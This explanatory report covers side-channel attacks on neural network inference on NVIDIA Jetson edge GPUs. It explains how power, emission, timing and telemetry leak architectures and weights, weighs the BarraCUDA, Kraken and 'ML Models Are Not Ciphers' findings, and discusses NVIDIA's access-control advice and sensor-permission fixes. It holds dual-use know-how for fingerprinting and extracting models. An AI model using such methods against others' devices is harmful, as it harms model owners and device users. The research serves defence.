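# Timing, power and thermal side channels in neural network inference on edge GPUs

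## How an edge GPU runs a neural network and why it gives off signals

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that carries information about what the machine is computing. Every electronic device has several. Without breaking into the software, an outsider can measure how long the device takes to finish a job, how its current varies, the weak electromagnetic fields it radiates and how much it warms up.

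An edge GPU is a small graphics processor in an embedded device, such as a security camera or a drone. It runs a trained neural network on the device, so the data doesn't have to be sent to a server. NVIDIA's Jetson modules are a common example. Anyone who buys or steals such a device can examine it in a laboratory.

Side-channel research began in the 1990s with timing and power attacks on the secret cryptographic keys in smartcards and similar devices. Researchers later used the same methods to attack neural networks. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, lists none from before 2018. That year, a team recovered the outlines of input images from an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits.

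### One image, five GPU kernels

A simple example is a network that sorts colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. Its first layer is a convolution, in which 16 filters slide across the image. At each position, each filter multiplies 27 pixel values (a 3-by-3 patch in three colours) by 27 weights, adds up the products and adds another learned number, the bias. ReLU, an activation function, then replaces negative results with zero, and a pooling layer halves the height and width. The second convolution has 32 filters and is also followed by ReLU and pooling. The final layer is a dense layer, where each of the ten outputs is a weighted sum of all 2,048 remaining values. The architecture is the types, sizes, order and connections of these layers. The weights are the numbers set by training, 25,578 in total including the biases.

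Developers often prepare such a network for a Jetson with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for turning trained models into fast GPU programs. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* describes a build phase in which TensorRT times the candidate GPU kernels for each layer on the actual chip and keeps the fastest. A GPU kernel is a function launched on the GPU, not a convolution filter, which many papers also call a kernel. The builder also merges layers where it can. The standard case in NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance* is a convolution followed by a ReLU, which become a single GPU kernel. The photograph sorter therefore runs as five GPU kernels, or fewer if a pooling layer merges as well.

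In the second phase, the finished program, which NVIDIA calls an engine, runs its GPU kernels for every image. The same input in the same environment gives the same output, except with a few layer types that draw random numbers or resolve ties arbitrarily. This regularity lets anyone measuring the device repeat an inference and average the measurements. Two builds of the same network may still differ, because timing noise can affect the choice between GPU kernels of nearly equal speed.

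The CPU launches GPU kernels into a stream, a queue that the GPU works through in order. TensorRT can also spread layers over several streams so that they overlap, but there is little to overlap in a plain chain, where each layer needs the previous layer's output. Each GPU kernel starts many threads, grouped into blocks. The hardware assigns each block to a streaming multiprocessor, a unit with its own arithmetic cores and registers. It also splits each block into warps, groups of 32 threads that execute the same instruction together on different data. If each thread computed one output value, the first convolution would need 16,384 threads, or 512 warps.

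*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) compares two Jetson generations. The Jetson Nano has one multiprocessor with 128 cores, and the Jetson Orin Nano has eight with 1,024 cores in total. In both, each multiprocessor has four schedulers, and each scheduler picks a ready warp in every clock cycle. Which warps are ready depends partly on when data arrives from memory, so the order of warps within a GPU kernel varies between inferences, even though the sequence of kernels stays the same.

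No single instruction can add 27 products. When Horvath and colleagues examined the machine code that TensorRT had produced for convolutions, they found a common pattern: the code clears 64 registers, then loops through loads and multiply-add instructions, then adds the bias and applies ReLU. During the loop a register holds a partial sum, the running total after some of the terms. Each step has the form

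new partial sum = old partial sum + weight × input.

A desktop graphics card has its own memory, so images have to be copied there from the CPU's memory. On a Jetson, the CPU and GPU share the same memory chips, so a program can avoid duplicate buffers and transfers, as NVIDIA's *CUDA for Tegra* notes. The traffic of both processors also passes through one memory controller.

### Where the signals come from

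Transistors are switches, and switching a wire between 0 and 1 means charging or discharging it. Textbooks give the average power of this activity as

P = αCV²f,

where C is the capacitance of the circuit (the charge it holds per volt), V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the share of the circuit that switches in an average cycle. Software acts on α. A multiplication drives different circuitry from a memory load, and the values being multiplied determine how many wires flip.

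*FinGraV (2024)*, a study of power on data-centre GPUs, found that an operation's ratio of arithmetic to bytes moved is a good first guide to which components of the chip draw the power. The values being processed can affect power just as much. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes two experiments on the A100, also a data-centre GPU. Bhalachandra and colleagues multiplied matrices of identical size and measured 67% more average power with random entries than with fixed ones. Gregersen and colleagues varied the distribution, similarity and placement of the values and saw power change by almost 40%. The likely reason is that different values cause different numbers of bit flips. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) notes that each of the A100's 3,456 double-precision arithmetic units takes in 192 bits, any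 of which may flip from one cycle to the next. None of this was measured on a Jetson, but the same physics applies to all such chips, and NVIDIA's *Hardware/Software Environment for Performance Measurements* warns TensorRT users in general that a network draws less power on all-zero inputs than on normal ones.

Electromagnetic emission has the same origin. A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, so an antenna close to the board picks up the current's rise and fall. The antenna can also single out one part of the board, whereas a meter on the supply line measures only the total.

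Run time grows with the amount of arithmetic and memory traffic. In the example network, the second convolution takes 1,179,648 multiply-adds and the first takes 442,368, so their durations are likely to differ. The dense layer takes only 20,480, but fetching data makes up a far larger share of its work because it uses each weight once, while the second convolution uses each weight 256 times.

The launches may matter more than any of this in such a small network. If every core of an Orin Nano completed one multiply-add per cycle at 625 MHz, the second convolution would take less than 2 microseconds, whereas NVIDIA's general figure for the time the CPU needs to launch a GPU kernel is 5 to 15 microseconds. The total time would then depend more on the number of GPU kernels than on their size. Larger layers stand out individually. NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarking* lists timings for a large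 image model on a non-Jetson GPU, where one layer takes 0.24 milliseconds and the next takes 0.10.

Temperature is the slowest of the three signals. Nearly all the electrical energy a GPU uses becomes heat, and the silicon, heatsink and board smooth out the resulting temperature changes over time. A layer that draws 5 extra watts for 40 microseconds releases 0.2 millijoules. If that heat stayed in a piece of silicon that needs 0.1 joule to warm by one degree, the temperature would rise by 0.002 °C. The on-chip sensors of a Jetson Orin have a precision margin of 0.5 °C. Temperature readings can therefore track the average load over seconds or minutes, but not individual layers.

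### How power and heat turn back into run time

A GPU kernel that needs a given number of clock cycles takes longer when the clock is slower, and a Jetson's clock speed rarely stays constant. Frequency scaling automatically adjusts the clock and voltage according to load, power limit and temperature. NVIDIA's power management guide, *Jetson Orin Nano Series, Jetson Orin NX Series, and Jetson AGX Orin*, gives the details for the current generation.

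The owner chooses a power mode, which caps the clocks. For the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano in its original configuration, the GPU cap is about 625 MHz in the 15-watt mode and 408 MHz in the 7-watt mode. The same number of cycles takes 53% longer at the lower cap, and the 7-watt mode also turns off half of the GPU's processor clusters. High temperatures can lower the clocks further. At 99 °C software begins to reduce the permitted frequencies step by step, and at 103 °C the hardware itself throttles the clocks. High current can also trigger throttling. On the 64-gigabyte AGX Orin, a momentary draw above 65 watts makes the hardware throttle the CPU and GPU clocks by 50% for a set period. The hardware doesn't notify the operating system when it throttles the clocks, but a program that samples cycle counters can detect the drop. Firmware also adjusts the memory clock to the workload, raising it when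 traffic exceeds 30% of the available bandwidth and lowering it when traffic falls below 20%.

The values in a computation can therefore affect how long it takes. More flipping bits draw more power, and if the chip reaches its limit, the clock slows and the job finishes later. In Bhalachandra and colleagues' test on an A100, the random matrices brought the GPU close to its design power and ran about 4% slower. Gregersen and colleagues, also using an A100, chose a matrix size that avoided steady throttling, and the average run time stayed the same to the microsecond while power varied. *DGEMM performance is data-dependent* (2019) reports an older experiment on CPUs, in which core frequencies rose and run times fell as matrix entries shared more of their final bits. The paper ends with the question of whether this effect could be used in a side-channel attack. A Jetson well below its power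 and temperature limits should behave like the unthrottled A100, with run time that depends on the layers and hardly at all on the numbers in them.

Frequency scaling also makes an observer's measurements harder to interpret. A device that was busy a minute ago starts the next job warmer, and may run the same network more slowly than it would have from a cooler start.

### Traces and leakage models

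A trace is a series of measurements of power, emission, time or temperature, recorded while the device works. In traces of the Jetson Nano's emission, Horvath and colleagues saw two convolution layers as separate segments, followed by the copying of the results. Within a layer, the signal fell almost to zero whenever the threads waited for one another.

Telling layers apart takes far less precision than telling numbers apart. The usual yardstick is the signal-to-noise ratio. At one chosen moment in the trace, part of the reading varies with the value of interest and the rest varies for other reasons:

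signal-to-noise ratio = variance due to the value ÷ variance due to everything else.

If the value shifts a reading by about 1 millivolt and other influences shift it by about 100, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 to 10,000, because it compares variances, which scale with the square of the shift. Averaging 10,000 repetitions of the same inference reduces random noise a hundredfold and raises the ratio to 1, but only if the traces line up in time. On a GPU they often don't, because the clock frequency varies, the warps drift, and hundreds of other threads switch transistors at the same time. Horvath and colleagues cite these reasons for why GPUs are harder to attack than microcontrollers and FPGAs.

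To connect a reading with a value, an analyst needs a leakage model, which is an assumption about how that value appears in a trace. Two leakage models are standard.

The Hamming weight of a value is its number of 1 bits, so the four-bit value 1011 has a Hamming weight of 3. In the Hamming weight model, the signal grows in proportion to this number. This model tends to fit when a value travels over a bus. The Hamming distance model instead uses the number of bits that differ between two successive values. When a register goes from 1011 to 1001, one bit flips, so the distance is 1. This model tends to fit when one value overwrites another in a register, as happens to a partial sum at every step.

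Here is such a step in four bits. The register holds 4 (binary 0100), the input is 3, and the weight is unknown.

| Weight | New partial sum | In binary | Hamming weight | Hamming distance from 0100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0100 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 0111 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 1010 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 13 | 1101 | 3 | 2 |

With this input, neither model distinguishes a weight of 1 from a weight of 3. If the input is 2 instead, the new sums are 6 (0110) and 10 (1010), at Hamming distances of 1 and 3 from the old value. Varied known inputs can thus distinguish weights that a single input cannot. Correlation analysis, the main tool for recovering weights, relies on this principle.

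### Three kinds of observer

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) sorts attackers by whether they only watch or also interfere, and by whether they need physical access. Attackers who only watch an edge GPU can do so from three positions, and what they can measure differs greatly between them.

Someone who has the device can open it and measure it with laboratory instruments. Horvath and colleagues took 10 billion readings a second and saw no leakage at rates below 5 billion. Ten billion readings a second is about eleven per clock cycle at the Jetson Nano's top speed of 920 MHz. The first convolution layer in their 16-bit test lasted 400,000 readings, or 40 microseconds.

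An ordinary program on the device, without administrator rights, can only use telemetry, the readings that the module offers to software. NVIDIA's *Tegrastats Utility* documents a tool that reports memory use, processor load, clock frequencies, temperatures and the power of each supply rail, and the examples run it without administrator rights. The tool prints one line a second by default and at most 1,000, because the interval is set in whole milliseconds. Even at the fastest setting, the 40-microsecond layer takes up only a twenty-fifth of an interval. The power sensor, an INA3221 chip that calculates current from the voltage drop across a small resistor, adds a further limit. NVIDIA's *Power Measurement Tool*, written for the company's vehicle computers, describes adjustable conversion times and averaging in the same chip, and reading it more often than it converts only returns old values.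 On the AGX Orin, the GPU also shares its power channel with the memory subsystem and the video engines.

A program that shares a GPU can learn about another application's GPU use by timing its own work. By default, NVIDIA GPUs give each application the whole processor for a slice of time before switching to the next. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues ran an empty loop on the GPU and timed it with functions available to any user, at a resolution of 0.5 microseconds. When the loop outlasted its slice, the measured time also included the other application's slices. The loops lasted between 0.5 and 10 milliseconds, which allows at most 2,000 readings a second with the shortest loop and 100 with the longest. Kim and colleagues tested three generations of NVIDIA GPUs but not a Jetson, so these figures do not describe the method's performance on an edge device.

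### Architecture, weights and input

The architecture, weights and input of a running network are all worth hiding. The architecture and weights normally belong to the company that trained the model. The input belongs to the person in front of the camera or microphone, and may be the most sensitive of the three.

The architecture also involves far fewer values than the weights. A few dozen numbers describe the architecture of the photograph sorter, and they influence coarse features such as the number and length of the GPU kernels. Even this toy network has 25,578 weights, and deployed networks have millions, whereas side-channel attacks on cryptography were designed to extract short keys.

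Recovering one secret can depend on knowing another. In the survey by Horváth and colleagues, every attack on weights either assumes a known architecture or recovers it first, while only two of the attacks on inputs use the weights. This is partly because an analyst needs the architecture to work out which weight is multiplied by which input, and when. Multiplication is symmetrical, so an analyst who also knows either the weights or the input can test guesses about the other.

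## Three views of how serious the leakage is

Nobody in this debate denies that edge GPUs leak information, but there is disagreement about what an attacker can do with it. Some researchers argue that anyone who owns a device can, with enough effort, extract the model inside it. Others accept that a network's architecture leaks but doubt that anyone can copy a whole trained network this way. NVIDIA advises its customers to keep attackers away from the hardware and to keep untrusted programs separate from sensitive ones.

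The two research positions come partly from the same people. Péter Horváth, Lejla Batina and Yuval Yarom worked on both *BarraCUDA*, the attack on Jetson modules that Horváth and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, and a later paper that casts doubt on such attacks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that an analyst can treat a network's weights like a cipher's key. Some of the doubts appeared earlier, in a 2024 survey by Horváth and colleagues, which warned that mistakes in one layer carry over into the recovery of the next.

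### What an attacker needs

Unlike a cryptographic key, which is useless if one bit is wrong, a copied network may work as well as the original even if its weights are slightly wrong. How serious a leak is therefore depends on what the attacker wants to do with the model.

The most demanding goal is an exact copy of the network, with the same architecture and bit-for-bit identical weights. Any input that fools such a copy is certain to fool the original. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, argues on the blog Computer Architecture Today that exact copies of large networks are practically impossible to obtain and that attackers can settle for less. An attacker only cares that the copy gives the same outputs as the original on the inputs that matter to them.

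An attacker can build such a working substitute from incomplete information. Rakin suggests starting with coarse facts about the weights, such as their signs, how many are zero and how many bits each takes up, and leaving the rest to training. Qaiss and colleagues propose keeping whichever early layers the attacker recovered and retraining the others, which takes less data than training from scratch but still takes some. Rakin cautions that attackers may not have any of the original training set.

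Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kraken* that many developers adapt an openly published model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes only a small subset of the weights. An attacker can download the published model and needs to extract only that subset.

Knowing a network's architecture is enough for some attacks. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants to fool a self-driving car's vision system without access to its weights. The attacker trains a stand-in network, finds small markings that make it misread a road sign, and puts those markings on a real sign. This attack works more often if the stand-in has the same architecture as the original. A good stand-in can also help an attacker find out whether a particular person's data was in a medical model's training set.

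The value of this information depends on how secret the architecture was. Qaiss and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows it, since architectures are often public or easy to infer. Rakin notes that most applications use some version of an existing model, so recovering the architecture often means working out which one. A leak therefore gives away much more about a design that a company developed itself than about a well-known one, where it saves the attacker some guesswork.

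### Why the owner of a device has the advantage

The argument that edge devices are exposed starts with physical access. Someone who buys a camera, drone or car with a model inside can open the case, remove the heatsink and measure for as long as they like, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers controls who can get near the hardware. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues assume that the device's software has no exploitable flaws, because their attack doesn't need any. Encrypting the stored model doesn't prevent the attack, since the GPU has to compute with the decrypted weights.

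The hardware also makes the owner's work easier. *Kraken* notes that the Jetson Orin Nano's chip has no metal lid, so the silicon is directly accessible, whereas other types of packaging can require chemical etching. The chip also has few multiprocessors. On a large GPU, an attacker would first have to find the ones running the network, and might need several probes to cover them all. A demanding network also tends to fill a small GPU, which leaves little room for other programs to run at the same time and blur the signal.

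Standard software makes the device predictable. An attacker can buy the same Jetson module, use TensorRT to build a network with the same architecture but with weights the attacker chooses, and then study its machine code and emissions. From this profiling, the attacker learns which partial sums the code computes and when each one leaks, before touching the target.

Horvath and colleagues argue in *Kraken* against the usual objection that a GPU runs so many threads at once that they hide any single value. They reason that the threads of a warp work on the same slices of weights or inputs, so an analyst can predict their combined energy use instead of following one thread and treating the others as noise. A convolution also reuses its weights, which gives the analyst many measurements that involve the same weight.

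Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker may not have to own the device. They recovered architectures from the emissions of desktop GPUs several metres away. They expect edge hardware in public places, such as computers built into lamp posts, to be vulnerable too, but they didn't test an edge GPU.

*BarraCUDA* says that copying a full network with millions of weights was beyond its team's computing resources. It considers the task feasible for a well-funded company or state, and notes that the work divides easily among many machines. For 16-bit weights on the Jetson Nano, the paper also expects deeper layers to need no more traces than early ones. If that is right, attacking a bigger network of this kind takes more computation but no more measurement. For 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, it says deeper layers would probably need more traces, because each partial sum depends on four weights,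 which an analyst would normally have to guess together.

This argument is weakest on the attacker's access to inputs. Correlation analysis requires known inputs, and for 8-bit weights the *BarraCUDA* attacker also has to choose them. Researchers in a laboratory can feed exact numbers into the network, but the owner of a finished camera with secure software can only hold pictures in front of the lens, and the sensor adds noise. An attacker who can't break into the software needs another way to learn the exact pixel values.

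### Why a network is harder to copy than a key

Qaiss and colleagues give their simulated attacker noise-free traces that contain exactly what the leakage model predicts. No real attacker has such traces. Any difficulties that remain must come from the networks themselves, so better measuring equipment can't remove them.

The paper compares neural networks with AES, a widely used encryption standard. In a typical attack on AES, the analyst knows the input and guesses the 16 bytes of the key one at a time, targeting a step close to the input. AES scrambles data so thoroughly that even neighbouring guesses for a key byte lead to very different bit patterns, so a wrong guess soon stands out. Its intermediate values also look random, which gives the analyst plenty of variation to work with.

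A network mostly multiplies and adds, so two weights close in value give almost the same result, and rounding can erase the difference. If a register keeps three significant digits and holds a partial sum of 52.4, adding either 0.112 or 0.113 gives 52.5. The register holds the same bits in both cases, so a measurement of that step can't tell the two apart. With another input the results may differ, but such ties become more common as the partial sum grows.

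A classifier also has to discard differences between images, since it should give the same answer for every photograph of a cat, even when the pixels are very different. The values in its deep layers therefore tend to vary less from one image to the next, which gives correlation analysis less variation to work with.

Depth also makes the attack harder, because the attacker knows only the first layer's input. The attacker has to calculate the second layer's inputs from the weights recovered in the first, and so on through the network. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues using 16-bit floating-point numbers, the number of traces needed rose steeply with depth, contrary to what the *BarraCUDA* team had expected for 16-bit weights.

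Qaiss and colleagues also criticise the tests of earlier attacks. Most of those attacks recovered only a few weights from early layers, and some targeted networks with random rather than trained weights. They add that *Kraken* assumes the attacker already knows the preceding weights.

Their own results, however, offer defenders little reassurance. The rounding that hides the last digit of a weight also means that digit barely affects the network's output. An attacker can't recover a weight whose input is always zero, but doesn't need it, because it has no effect on the output. Under ideal conditions, obtaining a working substitute took far fewer traces than obtaining an exact copy. But at a noise level estimated from the *BarraCUDA* measurements, the simulated attacker failed to obtain even a substitute.

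Part of this case may not apply to edge devices. The rounding problem arises with floating-point numbers, because the gap between neighbouring values widens as the numbers grow. Developers often convert networks to 8-bit integers to save time and memory. Qaiss and colleagues leave integer networks to future work, but note that these networks may be easier to attack.

### NVIDIA's answer: keep attackers away

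This account of NVIDIA's position relies on two short replies, as summarised in researchers' papers. After the *BarraCUDA* team reported its attack, NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage.

NVIDIA's other reply was to Kim and colleagues, whose *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* attack used a program sharing a desktop GPU to identify the networks being trained on it. NVIDIA acknowledged these findings too, but said that such channels are difficult to eliminate entirely without significantly reducing performance. It advised users with highly privacy-sensitive work to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU, using features of recent server-grade models. These include Multi-Instance GPU, which physically divides a GPU into separate partitions, and Confidential Compute, which protects a job's data from the rest of the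 system.

There is a good case for this approach, because a side-channel attacker needs either an instrument near the device or a program on it, and a defender who can deny both doesn't have to care what the chip leaks. Removing the leak can slow the GPU down, and speed is the reason for putting one in a camera or car. Horvath and colleagues warn that two defences from cryptography, shuffling and masking, slow the computation down, which may be unacceptable in a real-time system. Shuffling performs the multiplications in a new random order each time, and masking splits secret-dependent values into random shares.

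Restricting access has also worked before, at least in part. In 2018 researchers spied on other programs through the GPU's performance counters, and NVIDIA responded by limiting the counters to privileged users. Kim and colleagues report that another team later got around the restriction by installing an older driver in a virtual machine. Even Xiao and colleagues, whose own attack is physical, accept that defenders can effectively block attacks by programs that share the machine.

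Whether NVIDIA's advice fits an edge device depends on who the attacker is. A factory can lock up its inspection cameras, and a homeowner has good reason to keep strangers away from a living-room camera. In both cases, whoever controls access also has something to protect.

The advice fails if the manufacturer sells the camera to the attacker, because the manufacturer owns the model but the buyer controls access to the device. The manufacturer can still build in obstacles such as electromagnetic shielding, which Horváth and colleagues list as a possible countermeasure in *BarraCUDA*, but an owner with enough time and skill may be able to remove them. Insiders pose a similar problem. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine, and a hospital can hardly bar its staff from the equipment they work with.

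Isolation doesn't close this gap, because the Jetson Orin Nano is not a server-grade GPU and because neither separating programs nor encrypting memory stops an antenna from picking up the computation. Isolation is useful on an edge device that runs other companies' apps alongside the protected model. If the device runs only the manufacturer's software, there may be no hostile program to isolate.

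### Results that would settle the disagreements

The views conflict most clearly over how deep into a network an attacker can recover the weights. To resolve this, someone would have to try to recover every layer of a trained network from measurements of a real edge GPU, calculating each layer's inputs from the weights already recovered, not the true ones. Success would show that attackers can recover whole networks, but failure would not rule it out, since a better method might still succeed.

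For 8-bit integers, researchers could start with a simulation that repeats the noise-free test on an integer network, to see whether the number of traces needed still climbs with depth. If it does, floating-point rounding can't be the main obstacle, and the shrinking variation in deep layers becomes the more likely explanation.

The value of a partial leak should be measured against what an attacker could do without a side channel, using only public models and the device's answers. If a few recovered layers greatly reduce the training data an attacker needs, or a recovered architecture makes road-sign attacks much more reliable, the leak is serious even if nobody copies a full set of weights. Qaiss and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues have made similar comparisons, but the former used simulated traces and the latter used desktop GPUs.

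Claims about physical exposure need tests on finished products. In a camera test, the attacker should control only what the lens sees. Tests of attacks from a distance should use an antenna outside the closed case of a device with an edge GPU. Jetson modules draw much less power than desktop graphics cards, so their signals may not carry as far.

NVIDIA's remark about lost performance referred to programs that share a GPU, but the same question applies to defences against probes. Researchers can measure how much a defence slows an edge GPU and how many more traces an attacker then needs. If a defence slowed the GPU by a few per cent and forced the attacker to collect a thousand times as many traces, manufacturers would have little excuse for relying on access control alone.

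## What software on the device can learn about the model

A hostile program on an edge device can often work out which well-known network the device is running without special rights. It can read telemetry or, if it shares the GPU, time its own work. Such a program might arrive through a malicious app, a stolen remote login or a tampered software update.

In nearly all attacks of this kind, the attacker buys a similar device, runs a list of known networks on it, records traces of each, and trains a classifier to match new traces to the list. High accuracy therefore means that the classifier recognises networks it was trained on. If the victim runs an original design, the classifier can at best match it to a similar network on the list. These attacks reveal the architecture, or part of it, but not the weights.

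### Recognising a network by its memory use

The most direct evidence from Jetson modules comes from Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022), in *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*. On a Jetson Nano, they ran the monitoring tool tegrastats in the background, without administrator rights, while another program classified an image. They assumed the attacker knew the module type and that the device ran only one network at a time.

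The team trained its classifier on 12 common image networks from eight families. Networks in a family share a basic plan but differ in size, as ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet152 differ in their number of layers. The team recorded 400 runs per family, using four-fifths for training and the rest for testing. The classifier identified only the family, so random guessing would have been right one time in eight.

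Each run covered the whole program, from loading the image and network to computing the answer. Patwari and colleagues kept the middle eight seconds of each trace and rescaled each type of reading to a 0–1 range. This removed differences in how much memory other software was using, but it also hid the network's absolute size, so the classifier had to rely on the shape of the curves. It identified the right network family in 99% of test runs, though accuracy fell sharply when the traces were shorter than three seconds.

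The team repeated the experiment on two more powerful modules, the Jetson Xavier NX and the Jetson TX2. Memory use was the most telling single reading on all three:

| Readings given to the classifier | Nano | Xavier NX | TX2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory use only | 98.3% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| GPU load only | 94.2% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| CPU load only | 89.2% | 83.2% | 90.8% |
| All three | 99% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
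| All three, with unfamiliar members of known families | 87.2% | 79.8% | 95.6% |

The total memory use reported on a Jetson includes what the GPU holds in the memory it shares with the CPU. This total changes little from run to run, because a given network always needs about the same space. Processor load varies more, since it depends on how the operating system schedules the work and whether the data is already in a cache.

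The last row of the table shows a harder test, in which the classifier had to identify the family of a version it had not seen before, such as recognising ResNet34 as a ResNet. Memory was less dominant here. On the Xavier NX, the memory curves of two families looked alike, and memory alone gave 76.8% accuracy, slightly less than GPU load alone. The two together gave 86.6%.

Changing a network's task also made recognition harder. Patwari and colleagues replaced the last layer of each network so that it sorted small images into ten classes instead of a thousand. The original classifier then identified the right family in 71.7% of runs with familiar versions and never recognised the AlexNet family.

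The team restarted the program for every run, so the experiment leaves out a common situation. A security camera, for example, might load its network once and then process images for weeks. Its memory use, the most informative reading, would probably stay almost flat after start-up and provide little further information. The hostile program would have to be running when the camera started, or wait for a restart.

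Patwari and colleagues also measured how much knowing a network's family helps an attacker. They slightly altered images to fool the network DenseNet121, which normally classified about 83% of the test images correctly. Images prepared with networks from other families lowered its accuracy to between 51% and 64%, while images prepared with three DenseNets lowered it to 28%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of knowing the family, because one of the three was itself a DenseNet121. An attacker who knew only the family would have to guess the version or try them all.

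A defender could hide the pattern by running another program alongside the network. When the team ran an encryption program repeatedly processing 10 megabytes of data, accuracy for familiar networks fell to 86.4%. With 100 megabytes, it fell to 16.9%, close to guessing. But such a heavy program also slows the network it is meant to protect, and an attacker could train a new classifier on noisy traces.

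A manufacturer could also reserve tegrastats for administrators. This would stop the attack as the team carried it out, but Linux normally publishes total memory use and processor load in files that every program can read, and ordinary monitoring software relies on them. The manufacturer would have to isolate untrusted apps from those files too.

### The flaw in the Jetson power-sensor driver

Patwari and colleagues didn't use power readings, but for several years a flaw in the driver for the Jetson's INA3221 power sensor let unauthorised users obtain data on the system's power use. The entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2021-1071*, attributes this to improper access control. The flaw affected the Nano, TX1, TX2, Xavier NX and AGX Xavier modules with any version of NVIDIA's Jetson Linux before r32.5.

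Tenable's *CVE-2021-1071* (2021) lists a publication date of 26 January 2021 and severity scores of 2.1 out of 10 (low) under the older scoring system and 5.5 (medium) under the newer one. An attacker needs an account or a program on the device and can only read data.

The fix seems to have worked by tightening file permissions. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Permissions on sysfs ina3221 files for JP451*, a developer reports that only the administrator could read the sensor's current measurement on a Xavier NX with JetPack 4.5.1, which includes the fix, while any user could read it on another device. The developer was unhappy because the simplest workaround was to run the whole application as administrator. Restricting a sensor may therefore leave a device less secure than before if developers respond by giving ordinary programs full rights.

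The fix also did not cover the other readings. Patwari and colleagues' attack still worked on a Nano running JetPack 4.5, which is based on the repaired r32.5.

It is less clear whether current Jetson software lets programs read power without administrator rights. According to an NVIDIA reply to tjk in *AGX Xavier*, JetPack 5 moved the power readings to hwmon, Linux's standard interface for hardware sensors, so the old permissions may not apply to the new files. NVIDIA's manual shows tegrastats running without administrator rights, but the advice in the forum thread *Jtop or tegrastats can not find power* is to run it as administrator to see the power rails. In *Power Consumption in Python*, Orin owner naveen.crasta also reports needing administrator rights for the tool. Alumet's *Jetson plugin*, which measures power on Jetson Linux versions 32 to 36, needs permission to read the sensor's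 files, and users must check whether their system grants it.

These reports suggest that ordinary users often can't read the power sensors on recent Jetsons, but this may not be true of every module and release. A manufacturer can test its own product by logging in as an ordinary user and checking which sensor files are readable, and should repeat the test after each major update.

### What an open power sensor can reveal

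*AmpereBleed*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, shows why the permissions matter. Its experiment used a different board, whose chip combines ARM processor cores with an FPGA. Any program on the processor could use hwmon to read the board's INA226 sensors, which work the same way as the Jetson's INA3221.

The network ran on the FPGA, and the manufacturer had encrypted the circuit's design files to protect it. Zhang and colleagues ran 39 image networks for five seconds each and trained a classifier on the current readings. The classifier identified the exact network 99.7% of the time, and 98% of the time with only one second of data. The sensor produced a new value only every 35 milliseconds, which is far too slow to follow individual layers, but each network repeated the same work, and its average current and slower variations were distinctive enough to identify it.

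The results also show that coarser readings may give little protection. The sensor reports current in steps of 1 milliamp and power much more coarsely, in steps of 25 milliwatts. Accuracy with the power readings was still 98.9%. Only the voltage readings were nearly useless, at 11.6%, because the board's regulators hold the voltage almost constant.

A Jetson's sensor may not give the same accuracy, because the FPGA had its own current sensor, whereas some Jetsons measure the GPU together with other components, and a GPU runs networks differently. But the experiment suggests that even a slow power sensor can be a risk. Zhang and colleagues recommend restricting sensor access to administrators, and acknowledge that this can break legitimate programs for monitoring performance and detecting faults. The restriction also requires a driver or kernel update, which many older devices will never receive.

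### Clock speed as a clue

Ordinary programs can often read the clock speed too. *Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services* (Malan, Peluso and colleagues, 2023) used it to identify networks on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Jetson TX2. The networks ran on the CPU in both cases, so the experiment did not test an edge GPU.

At first, Malan and colleagues sent one query right after another, and the method failed because every network pushed the CPU to its top speed and the traces looked the same. They then inserted pauses of 5, 20, 50 and 100 milliseconds between queries. Suppose one network takes 5 milliseconds to answer and another takes 100. With a 20-millisecond pause, the first keeps the processor busy for a fifth of the time and the second for five-sixths, so frequency scaling sets a lower clock speed for the first.

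With 40 seconds of such queries, the classifier could tell 12 networks apart. Its accuracy depended on the governor, the part of the operating system that chooses the clock speed. On the TX2, accuracy was 99.2% with a governor that reconsidered the speed every half millisecond, and 83.5% with one that reconsidered it every 300 milliseconds and changed it only one step at a time. A slower governor leaks less, but it is also slower to raise the speed for new work and to lower it to save power.

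The attacker has to insert the pauses, so this attack suits a device that answers queries from other machines, such as an edge server in a factory, but not a camera that processes its own images at a fixed rate. Hiding the clock speed may not help much against an attacker who can send timed queries, because that attacker can also time the answers. On the TX2's CPU, answers took from 4 to 89 milliseconds, depending on the neural network.

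### Profilers reveal more, but need more access

Developers use profilers to see which GPU kernels a program runs and how long they take, and an attacker with access to one needs hardly any other measurement. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) profiled 90 architectures, including language models, on two larger NVIDIA GPUs, a Tesla T4 for data centres and a Quadro RTX 8000 for workstations.

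For each type of GPU kernel, the researchers recorded only summary figures, such as the number of calls and the average and total time, and not the order in which the kernels ran. This was enough because NVIDIA's libraries choose different GPU kernels for different types and sizes of layer. A convolution with 3-by-3 filters, for example, may use a different GPU kernel from one with 5-by-5 filters. With three of these figures, the best classifiers identified the exact architecture almost every time. They still succeeded after the researchers pruned the networks to half their capacity.

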